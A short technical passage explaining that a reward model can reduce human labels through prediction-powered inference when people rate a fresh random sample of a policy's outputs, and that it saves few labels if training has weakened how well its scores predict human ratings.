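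The reward model can still reduce the number of human labels needed, through prediction-powered inference, if people rate a fresh random sample of the chosen policy's outputs, as in a residual audit. It will save few labels, though, if training has made its scores predict people's ratings of those outputs poorly.
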